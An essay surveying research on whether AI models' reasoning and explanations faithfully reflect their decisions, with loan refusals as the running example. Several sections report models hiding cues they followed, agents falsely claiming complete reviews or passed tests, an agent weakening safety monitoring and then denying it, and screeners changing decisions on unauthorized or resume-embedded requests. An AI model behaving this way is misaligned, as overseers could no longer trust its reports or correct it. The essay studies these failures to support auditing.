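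Instructing models to name the source of every relevant piece of information did not reliably close the gap between how openly they acknowledged cues from tools and cues from user messages. The gap narrowed for seven models and widened for four. For four of the seven, it narrowed mainly because the models became less open about cues in the user's message.

### When a model needs its reasoning

Emmons and colleagues argue that not every influence on a model can stay hidden. If acting on a cue takes several steps, the model may have to write them down, where a reader can see them.

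They tested this only on Google's Gemini models. Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the experiment on 11 models from six families, using 60 difficult science questions that each model could usually answer. The cues were either simple, stating a wrong answer, or complex, giving a calculation whose result pointed to the wrong answer.

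Dhoot and colleagues measured how often each model followed the cue without disclosing it. They then subtracted how often the model chose the same wrong answer without a cue, so that ordinary mistakes would not count. With simple cues, the difference ranged from 3 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and Nemotron3-120B to 38 for GPT-5.5. With complex cues, it fell close to zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 4.8 still followed many complex cues, but it almost always disclosed them.

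The experiment can't show why models were less likely to follow a cue without mentioning it. A model might ignore a complex cue because it can't do the calculation, or because spelling out the cue makes the model less likely to use it.

In lending, the easiest influences for a model to hide are probably those it can use without working anything out, such as a postcode or a manager's opinion. It would be harder to hide how it estimated an applicant's spare income from a year of bank transactions.

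Models differ in which tasks they need written reasoning for. Most of the models needed it to multiply large numbers, but Claude Opus 4.8 was at most 12 points less accurate without it. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) found that many leading models become more accurate when given meaningless filler text before answering. Claude Opus 4.5 improved from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task and from 71.8% to 81.8% on another. A model can therefore do some of the work behind an answer without leaving a readable record of it.

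Models can also be open about their reasoning when they don't need to write it down. Dhoot and colleagues tried five kinds of calculation, including some that particular models could do without writing anything. No model silently followed more than 30% of the cues of any kind. The researchers warn that this openness could disappear if developers trained models to satisfy a monitor that reads their reasoning.

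Ordinary training can also change how open a model is about what influenced its answer. Dhoot and colleagues tested four versions of OLMo 3 saved at successive stages of training. The version saved after training on example answers followed simple cues most often but was also the most open about them. It often worked out the correct answer, wrote that the planted answer was different, and wrote that it would go with the planted one anyway. The next version, saved after training on comparisons between better and worse answers, followed fewer cues but hid more of them. It tended to argue for the planted answer as if it had reached that answer independently.

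### Editing the reasoning

Another way to test a chain of thought is to change it and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, then had the model finish. How much the answer depended on the reasoning varied considerably between tasks.

*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) points out that removing steps shows whether the model needs its written reasoning, while inserting an error shows whether that reasoning constrains what the model does next. A model might reach the right answer without any written steps and still follow a wrong step inserted into its text.

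*Breaking the Chain* (2026) applies this idea to models that fill in a structured record before deciding. Suppose a loan model completes a checklist of warning signs and must refuse any applicant with two or more. The examiner first checks whether each decision follows from its checklist, then edits the checklist and checks whether the model's new decision follows from the edited version.

Checking decisions only against their original checklists can make a model look more reliable than it is. Suppose 95 of 100 decisions match their original checklists, but only 60 match both before and after the edits. In the 35 cases that match only before the edits, the model probably reached its decision some other way and filled in a checklist that happened to agree.

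An answer that stays the same after such a change doesn't prove that the reasoning was false. The model may have worked out the same reasons internally and written them down accurately. The edited text may also be unlike anything the model would write, so the model's response to it may not reveal much about normal cases.

*Thought Branches* (2025) has the model rewrite the rest of its reasoning from different points. Researchers can then compare the resulting answers to see where a hint the model doesn't mention takes effect. The hint might change how the model frames the question at the start or slightly bias many sentences along the way.

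### What an unmentioned cue proves

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) object that hint experiments count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. A short text has to leave out most of what happens inside a model, so omitting the hint doesn't make the rest of the text false.

They gave cues to three small models and found that at least 80% of the influenced answers came with reasoning that didn't mention the cue. For these same answers, they tested whether the reasoning still affected the result. Replacing it with three dots changed more than 20% of the answers in many of the settings they tried, and up to 60% in one. They also trained the model to forget individual reasoning steps and checked whether its answer changed when it responded without any reasoning. For one of the models, forgetting a single step changed the answer in at least half of the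 cases they could test.

Zaman and Srivastava also measured the cue's direct and indirect effects on the answer. The direct effect is how much more likely the cued answer becomes when the researchers add the cue but keep the original reasoning. The indirect effect is how much more likely it becomes when they leave out the cue but insert the reasoning that the model wrote with the cue present.

Suppose the probability of a refusal is 10% without the cue or the new reasoning, 30% with only the cue, and 35% with only the new reasoning. The cue's direct effect is then 20 percentage points, and its indirect effect, through the reasoning, is 25. When the cue was a professor's opinion, all three small models showed an indirect effect on every dataset. So the reasoning helped cause the answers, even though it never mentioned the professor.

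Their third argument is less convincing. They ran each question many times and estimated the chance that at least one of k influenced answers would disclose the cue:

chance = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here n is the number of influenced answers, c is the number that disclose the cue, and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers from n. If 2 of 10 answers disclose the cue, the chance of finding at least one disclosure is 20% in a random sample of one answer and 78% in a random sample of five.

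For one model and the professor cue, the chance that at least one of 16 answers disclosed the cue was nearly 90%. Zaman and Srivastava interpret this as evidence that the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful. But a model that disclosed the cue at random in only 13% of its answers would also reach about 89%. They reply that the chance hardly rose with more answers for other kinds of cue, which they would not expect if disclosure were random. A very low disclosure rate for those cues could produce the same pattern, though.

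Zaman and Srivastava acknowledge that the language model they used to detect disclosures was often wrong. Only 36% of the cases it marked as disclosures were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. The results of the first two tests held when the researchers kept only cases whose reasoning contained no words from the cue.

Their objection is a good reason not to dismiss a chain of thought merely for leaving something out. But it doesn't help a bank that copies an incomplete one into a refusal letter, because US law requires the letter to include every principal reason. If the branch manager's opinion turned an approval into a refusal, a letter that omitted it would be inaccurate even if everything else in it were true.

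### Predicting a model from its explanation

An explanation that correctly describes how a model decides should help a reader predict the model's other decisions. Researchers can test this without planting a cue. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a two-phase procedure. In the first phase, a predictor, usually another language model, sees a question, the first model's answer and an altered version of the question, then predicts how the first model will answer the altered version. In the second phase, it predicts again after reading the first model's explanation.

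*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses both people and language models as predictors. Kim and colleagues graded their FAX explanations in a similar way, but the two-phase version also measures how well the predictor would have done without the explanation.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the improvement in two ways:

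gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without it)

Suppose a predictor sees 100 altered loan applications. It correctly predicts the loan model's decision on 70 without the explanations and on 79 with them. The gain is 9 percentage points, and since there were 30 errors to correct, the normalised gain is 9 ÷ 30, or 30%. A predictor that improved from 90 to 93 would gain only 3 points but have the same normalised gain.

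The comparison is essential because general knowledge often accounts for much of the result, as the FAX experiments showed. If the bank reported only the 79, its explanations would seem much more informative than they were.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, mostly about health, income, employment and bank marketing. Most of the altered questions came from real records that differed from the original in at most two details, so they described plausible people. Explanations helped for every model, with gains of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11% to 36.5%. The researchers reached the same conclusion using the models' chains of thought instead of explanations written for users.

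A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations from other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decision-making that an outsider lacks.

However, about 6% to 15% of the explanations misled all five predictors. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between doing nothing, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It did nothing, and explained that it avoided intervening when the same number of people would die either way. But when the men and women changed places, it swerved.

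*Would this change your answer?* (2026) found much less benefit. It tested two Qwen models' explanations of their unusual behaviour and mistakes in response to open-ended requests, using five predictors. The models' ordinary explanations did not improve the predictions. After the researchers trained the models to explain themselves, the explanations helped weak predictors but made strong ones less accurate. The trained models confidently named specific changes that would alter their behaviour, but were often wrong.

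Much of this disagreement may come from the difference in tasks. Most of Mayne and colleagues' questions were yes-or-no decisions about a person described by a short list of facts, which is close to an ordinary loan application. But a customer who disputes a decision may have encountered the kind of unusual behaviour that the other study tested.

### When the explanation gives the answer away

A predictor can also do well because the explanation reveals the decision, a problem called answer leakage. If the explanation ends with "so this applicant should be refused", a predictor that has to guess the decision on the original application will be right even if every reason before that sentence is false.

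The two-phase test avoids the simplest form of leakage, because the predictor is given the original answer from the start and has to predict the answer for a changed case. An explanation can still leak information in a subtler way. If it calls the application "extremely weak", the predictor can guess that small changes will not lead to an approval. The explanation reveals how far the applicant was from the threshold, but not which factors put her there.

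An examiner can reduce this problem by giving the predictor the loan model's score in both phases, so that the explanation gets no credit for revealing the score. The loan model's decision should also change in enough of the altered applications that a predictor who always repeats the original decision does badly.

A high normalised gain can help a bank choose between two ways of generating explanations, but it is an average, so it can't show that the reasons in one applicant's letter were right.

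### What agents report and what they did

When an AI agent finishes a task, it usually writes a report of what it did. An examiner can check much of this report directly. For example, if the agent writes that it read all 14 documents in a loan file, the examiner can use the log of its actions to see whether it opened them.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues made this comparison for 12 models in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They asked agents to review collections of files, such as the code of a payments service or a set of mathematical proofs, and planted defects for them to find. The collections were small enough for every model to process in full. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line of it that appeared nowhere else.

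| What the agent did | Share of 1,140 runs | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Skipped files and admitted it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Skipped files without mentioning it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Skipped files and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents skipped at least one file in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a misleading report. That share ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that admitted skipping files missed the most defects, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

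Smyth and colleagues also required some agents to delegate parts of the work to other agents. These teams were more likely to open every file, but when they skipped files, their reports were no more honest.

The test included only five tasks, which the researchers made demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce false claims, so the percentages don't apply to agents' work in general. They do show that a lender should check the log before accepting an agent's statement that it has read the whole file.

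Reports from everyday work leave out a lot too. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which software developers used coding agents. The final report mentioned only about one in eleven of the agent's actions. A typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims, so most of these omissions were ordinary summarising.

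Some of the claims had no support in the log. One agent reported that all tests had passed, when it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported that it had sent its changes to the shared repository, but the log contained no command to do so.

Agents also tended to describe the work they had planned. When an agent departed from its stated plan, the order of steps in its report resembled the plan more than the recorded actions. For example, a lending agent might plan to confirm an applicant's income with her employer, skip that step, and still write a report that follows the plan. A report that matches the plan is therefore weak evidence that the agent carried out the plan.

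When another language model compares reports with logs, it can accept claims that the logs don't support. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich checked 99 claims by hand and found support in the log for 36% of them, while their language model accepted 67%. They did not choose the claims to be representative, so 36% is not an estimate of how often agents tell the truth. Where possible, an examiner should instead use simple rules, such as searching the log for the command that a claim describes.

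A log of actions is not always enough either, because an action can fail. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compared agents' claims of success with the final state of the systems they had worked on. The rate of false success ranged from 13% to 89%, depending on the model. In one benchmark, the rate was 3% where an independent process could verify the agent's actions and 44% to 52% where none could. If an agent reports that it has corrected an applicant's address, the bank should check the stored address as well as the log.

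Developers have seen similar behaviour in their own systems. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied doing so.

An action log can settle whether an agent opened a document, but not why it refused the applicant.

### Reasons that match the resume

An examiner can learn from comparing a model's reasons with the evidence it was given, as a hiring audit from November 2026 shows. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four open-weight models as resume screeners. They wrote 210 artificial resumes for 14 jobs, so they knew which qualifications each resume contained.

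The models sometimes misreported those qualifications. When Roy and colleagues removed the evidence for three required qualifications and asked the models to assess each one, DeepSeek-V4-Pro detected 87% of the removals and MiniMax-M3 only 26%. If a model cites a missing qualification as a reason to shortlist someone, anyone with the resume can see that the reason is false.

Roy and colleagues also tested what happened to the stated reasons when someone made an unauthorized request to change a decision. Some requests came from staff without authority to make exceptions, and others were hidden in the resumes. The researchers compared 2,191 pairs of assessments, one made with such a request and one without.

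In all 93 pairs where the decision changed, the new justification introduced an inconsistency. In one case, the model had rejected a candidate for lacking a required qualification. After the request, it shortlisted the candidate and reported that the resume met the requirement. This is unsurprising, because an accurate reading of the same resume would rarely support the opposite decision. A company could therefore catch many such changes by checking the reasons against the resume.

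A new inconsistency also appeared in eight of the 2,098 pairs where the decision stayed the same. An examiner who looked only at changed decisions would have missed these eight.

Managers can also make legitimate exceptions, and Roy and colleagues want records to show them clearly. A candidate can be shortlisted because they have the qualification or because a manager waived the requirement. If the model reports a waived qualification as present, a later reviewer can't tell whether the decision rested on evidence, an exception or a mistake.

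The audit tests only whether reasons are consistent with the resume and the permissions in force. Roy and colleagues say it doesn't establish whether an explanation faithfully represents the model's internal computation.

They also found that all four models picked the stronger of two resumes more often when it came second. When it came first, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked the weaker resume more than half the time. A model could justify such a choice by citing the candidate's experience with databases, and the resume might fully support that. To find out whether the order had determined the choice, the examiner would have to swap the resumes and run the model again.

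## What someone outside the company can verify

An applicant who receives a refusal letter can't rerun the application to find out whether the reasons in the letter are accurate, though a bank employee can. What anyone else outside the bank can check depends on how much the bank lets them see.

| Checker | What they have | What they can test |
|---|---|---|
| One applicant | Her own details, the decision and the letter | Whether the reasons fit her file |
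| A group of applicants | Many people's details, decisions and letters | Whether a reason given for one refusal also led to others |
| An auditor with query access | The model's answer to any application the auditor submits | What the current model's decisions depend on |
| An examiner with the model and its logs | The original inputs and the version that made the decision | What one particular decision depended on |

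### One applicant and one letter

In *The Bouncer Problem*, Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) compare a refused applicant with someone turned away from a nightclub. A bouncer who rejects people because of their skin colour will not admit it, and may blame their shoes. The person turned away can check that they are wearing those shoes, but not whether the bouncer rejects everyone else who wears them.

The woman who was refused the car loan can likewise confirm that she paid late and moved recently, but she can't confirm that either fact led to the refusal.

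Le Merrer and Trédan prove that no cleverer check would help the applicant. Suppose the law lets a bank use only three yes-or-no facts about each applicant. These facts have eight possible combinations, and a rule can approve or refuse each one, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. Reversing every decision in a rule that refuses her produces a rule that approves her, so exactly half of the rules, 128, refuse her using only permitted facts. A bank that had refused her because of her race could give any of these 128 rules as its reason, and it would be consistent with everything she knows.

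The proof assumes that every explanation is complete, which favours the applicant, but real explanations often leave things out. Le Merrer and Trédan cite Andreou and colleagues, who found that Facebook's explanations of why users saw particular adverts were incomplete and could mislead.

### Comparing applicants

A second applicant can sometimes expose a false reason. Suppose the woman's neighbour has the same income, debts, late payments and length of residence, but a newer car, and the bank lends to him. Then the two reasons in her letter can't be the whole explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan call the two neighbours an incoherent pair, because they match on every input the bank admits to using but get different decisions. If a model relies on a hidden input, at least one such pair must exist among all possible applicants. However, the bank may have updated its model between the two applications,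 so the neighbours should compare dates before accusing it.

Failing to find two applicants who differ only in forbidden details but get different decisions proves very little, because such pairs can be rare even when a model uses those details. Le Merrer and Trédan trained 30 small neural networks on German credit data and treated four inputs as forbidden: employment, sex and marital status, age, and being a foreigner. Replacing these four details in real applicants' records with another person's changed only 4.25% of the decisions. Replacing only sex and marital status changed 0.27%.

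If a share p of pairs is incoherent, the chance of finding none in n random pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Reducing that chance to 1% takes 107 pairs at the higher rate and 1,704 at the lower one. The paper gives 160 and 2,555 pairs for 99% confidence, but these figures correspond to 99.9%.

The researchers also built their pairs to match on every other input. Two real applicants very rarely share 20 other details, so a group that only collects letters may have no pairs to compare.

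The group could instead train a mimic model on its members' decisions, but similarly accurate mimics can lead to different explanations. Rawal and colleagues built two mimics of Amazon's product recommendation system, and the SHAP explanations of the two contradicted each other.

### How many explanations a group would need

A group can test an explanation against similar people even when it has no exact matches. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out how many people this takes. Their auditor, which could be a regulator or a campaign group, receives a random sample of applicants with the model's decision and explanation for each. It can't choose the applicants or submit its own.

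They divide each explanation into two parts. The local region, Rₓ, is the set of cases that the explanation for applicant x covers. The local rule, gₓ, is a simple rule that should match the model, f, inside that region. For the car loan, the region might be everyone with late payments and a car more than ten years old, and the rule might be "refuse". Three definitions follow:

- The **local loss** is the share of people in the region for whom the rule and the model disagree, or Pr[gₓ(x′) ≠ f(x′), given that x′ is in Rₓ]. If the bank lends to 5% of the people in the region, the local loss is 5%.
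- The **local mass** is the region's share of all applicants, Pr[x′ is in Rₓ].
- The **locality**, λ, is the smallest local mass of any explanation the method gives.

If the region contained only the applicant, the local loss would be zero, but the simple rule would explain nothing. A rule covering everyone would have to stand in for the whole model.

The auditor chooses a threshold γ for the local loss and estimates what share of explanations have a loss of at least γ. The estimate has a tolerance of ε₁ for the threshold and ε₂ for the share. With γ = 20%, ε₁ = 0.25 and ε₂ = 0.05, the estimate can fall anywhere between the share of explanations with a loss of at least 25%, minus 5 percentage points, and the share with a loss of at least 15%, plus 5 points.

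The upper bound gives a sample size that is large enough. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, it is

n ≈ 1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

With the values above, this comes to about 4,400 applicants if every region covers at least 10% of people, and 40,400 if the smallest covers 1%. The auditor splits the sample in two and tests the explanations from one half against the decisions in the other.

The lower bound gives a sample size that is too small. An auditor can be wrong at least a third of the time if

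n ≤ c₀ / (ε λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two tolerances, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, regions a tenth of the size require almost ten times as many applicants.

The lower bound assumes that γ is below 1/3, both tolerances are below 1/48, and λ is less than ε₂². It also assumes that at least one input varies continuously, so that people almost never share an exact value. Under these conditions, for every auditor there is some model and explanation method on which it would fail, though other models may be easier to audit.

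### The case of 20 inputs

The sample size therefore depends on how small the regions are. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which the regions must be tiny for the explanations to be accurate. The applicants lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one decision on the inner and outer spheres and the opposite decision on the middle one. Each explanation covers a ball around one applicant and separates the two decisions with a flat boundary. Because the spheres curve, a flat boundary works only very close to the applicant. For anyone on the outer sphere, either the local loss is at least 1/6 or the region's share of applicants is at most 3^(1 − d), where d is the number of inputs.

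| Inputs | Largest share of applicants in the region | Applicants needed to expect 100 in the region |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 3 | 300 |
| 5 | 1 in 81 | 8,100 |
| 10 | 1 in 19,683 | about 2 million |
| 20 | 1 in 1.16 billion | about 116 billion |

With 20 inputs, the share is at most 3⁻¹⁹. Even if every adult in the United States joined the group, it would probably not include anyone else from the region, so the group could not tell whether the explanation was accurate or invented.

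These figures illustrate the difficulty, but they are not a proved minimum for real lenders. Credit applicants' data do not lie on spheres, and the lower bound applies to a different kind of explanation, which uses box-shaped regions with a single decision in each. The bound's constants are also small, so with both tolerances at 0.01 and λ at 3⁻¹⁹, it rules out no sample larger than about 8 million.

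Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg accept that Anchors explanations can be auditable for tables with few inputs, such as the five in the car loan. They expect explanations of images to be extremely local, but they base this on published examples and did not measure it. They stress that passing their audit is necessary but not sufficient, because an explanation can match the model's decisions on nearby inputs and still mislead people in another way.

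Shapley values fall outside the framework because they don't come with a clear region or local rule. This is a serious gap, since many lenders' tools use them. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) partly fill it by asking instead whether an explanation is informative, meaning that it rules out some pattern of outputs for other people that was still possible given the applicant's own output.

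For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP values are not informative in this sense, and collecting more explanations does not help. The values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for people who share at least one exact input value with the applicant. A deep enough tree can keep all of these the same and still produce any outputs for any finite sample of other people.

This result is about certainty, and Günther and colleagues leave open whether many explanations could make some models very unlikely, which might be enough for a regulator. They also show that SHAP values become informative if the recipient knows the tree has limited depth. A lender could therefore make its explanations more useful by publishing a limit on its model's complexity, without revealing the model.

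### Choosing among explanations

A bank that calculates its explanations honestly still has many to choose from. If it expects a refused applicant to contest its decision, it has no incentive to pick the explanation that would help her most. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) contrasts this adversarial situation with cooperative ones, such as developers debugging their own model.

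The bank can choose the explanation method, its settings, the model and the people the method compares the applicant with. In a simple example with two inputs, changing the comparison group moved almost all of the Shapley attribution from one input to the other. On the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For a typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals generated with one type of model also worked for another type. They also cite several demonstrations that companies can deliberately manipulate explanations.

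Suppose either a newer car or $20,000 more income would have got the car loan applicant the loan. A bank that did not want to discuss old cars could mention only income in every letter, and each letter would still pass an accuracy test. A group that compared letters might at least notice that none mentioned cars.

Bordt and colleagues conclude that a complicated model's decision has no unique true reason. I think this goes too far, because some questions about reasons have definite answers, such as whether a newer car would have changed the decision. They also argue that an examiner who can query the model should ignore the bank's explanations and test the decisions directly. This is good advice for someone looking for discrimination. But lenders have a legal duty to give accurate reasons, so someone also has to test the reasons in their letters.

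### Querying the model

Query access removes the main obstacle that a group faces. An auditor who wants to know how the model treats people in a small region can invent applicants there, without having to wait for real ones. Yadav, Moshkovitz and Chaudhuri (2022), in *XAudit*, give a formula for checking the stated precision of an Anchors explanation this way:

chance of an error of Δ or more ≤ 2e^(−2Δ²n)

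The auditor needs 738 queries to be 95% sure that an estimate is within 5 percentage points of the true value, whether the model has five inputs or 500. But the invented applicants have to resemble the real people in the region, so the auditor needs some knowledge of who applies.

*XAudit*'s main finding is that honest explanations can make an audit much less work. The auditor wants to know whether an input, such as sex, ever changes a decision. Without explanations, the auditor can submit random pairs of applications that differ only in that input. If the decisions differ in 1% of such pairs, testing 459 pairs gives a 99% chance of finding at least one difference.

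If the model is linear and the company returns the closest counterfactual, one query is enough to work out the relative weights of the inputs, because the shortest route from a refusal to an approval changes each input in proportion to its weight. If the closest approved applicant has fewer late payments and a newer car but the same length of residence, then length of residence has no weight.

Other explanations help less reliably. An Anchors explanation may save no queries in the worst case, but typical ones cut the number by more than half on one income dataset. For decision trees, the company returns the path the application took, and the auditor changes one answer at a time to explore other branches. On credit default data, auditing a tree 15 levels deep took 54 queries on average with paths, compared with 905 with random pairs.

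All these savings depend on the company telling the truth. If it may be lying about its explanations, the auditor has to check them first, and Yadav and colleagues show that this can take more queries than auditing without explanations. Estimating the precision of one Anchors explanation to within 1 percentage point takes about 18,400 queries, far more than the 459 pairs. If the company answers all the auditor's queries from a model other than the one it really uses, the auditor can't detect it.

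*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests whether more access helps to detect dishonest answers. In the experiment, a developer sometimes returned a small model's response to a different input. The researchers trained detectors to tell false responses from honest ones, and measured how often a detector rated a random false response as more suspicious than a random honest one. Detectors that saw only the model's decisions did so 50% of the time, no better than chance. Adding the model's raw score raised this rate by an average of 8 percentage points, and adding its internal layers raised it by about 11 more.

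Internal access was much less useful for measuring how differently a model treated two groups. It reduced the average error by only 1 to 3 percentage points, while more queries often reduced it by 4 to 10. A company that refuses to show its model's internals could still support a useful fairness audit by allowing more queries. The models in both experiments were small and used invented data, so the exact figures won't carry over to a bank.

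Outside investigators may not even get query access. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices on the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they could not query the main model involved. Query access also normally reaches only the current model, so if the model that refused a borrower has been replaced, more queries won't reach it.

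### Proving where an explanation came from

Cryptography can stop a company from switching models without making it reveal the one it uses. *ExpProof* (Yadav, Laufer et al., 2025) combines two existing tools. The first, a commitment, is a string of characters that the company calculates from its model and publishes. It reveals nothing about the model's weights, but the company can't later produce a different model that matches it. The second, a zero-knowledge proof, shows that someone did a calculation correctly on secret data, without revealing the data.

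The bank first publishes the commitment. It then sends each applicant a decision, a LIME explanation and a proof, which the applicant's software checks against the commitment. LIME works from randomly altered copies of the application. The bank and the applicant each supply a random number, and the sum determines the copies, so neither can steer the result.

Yadav and colleagues measured the computing resources required on a server with 64 processors. They also tested BorderLIME, which first looks for a nearby case with the opposite decision and then explains the model's behaviour around that case.

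| | LIME | BorderLIME |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce a proof | 1.17 minutes | 4.85 minutes |
| Time to check it | 0.11 seconds | 0.30 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 10.4 KB | 18.3 KB |

Other versions of LIME took up to about 1.5 minutes to prove and 0.12 seconds to check, with proofs of up to 13 KB. Any applicant with a phone could check a proof that quickly verified. Producing the proofs takes far more computation, and a bank with 1,000 applications a day would keep one such server busy for almost 20 hours. The models were also tiny, either neural networks with two layers of 16 neurons or groups of five or six decision trees, so the experiment doesn't show how much computation proofs for a large credit model would take.

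A valid proof shows that the committed model made the decision and that the bank ran LIME correctly on that model. The explanation can still be unfaithful, because LIME can miss a factor that mattered. Suppose LIME uses only the model's decisions, and its altered copies of the woman's application all have cars between 12 and 16 years old. If the model refuses every copy, the decisions don't vary, so LIME gives the car no weight. A four-year-old car would have got her the loan, but the proof is still valid because the bank followed the procedure.

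BorderLIME reduces this problem, but neither version protects against a model that its developers trained to produce harmless-looking explanations for biased decisions. Yadav and colleagues say that protection would require a further proof of how the bank trained the model. *ZKBoost* (2026) develops such a proof for XGBoost, a popular method based on decision trees. A proof also doesn't show that the bank entered the right car, or that the reasons in its letter match the LIME explanation.

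*XAudit* assumes that explanations are honest, and proofs like these could partly support that assumption. However, ExpProof covers only LIME, while the single-query audit relies on the closest counterfactual.

A commitment would also help an examiner, such as a regulator or a court's expert, who later obtains the model and its logs. The examiner could confirm that the bank had handed over the model it committed to, then replay the refused application with a newer car.
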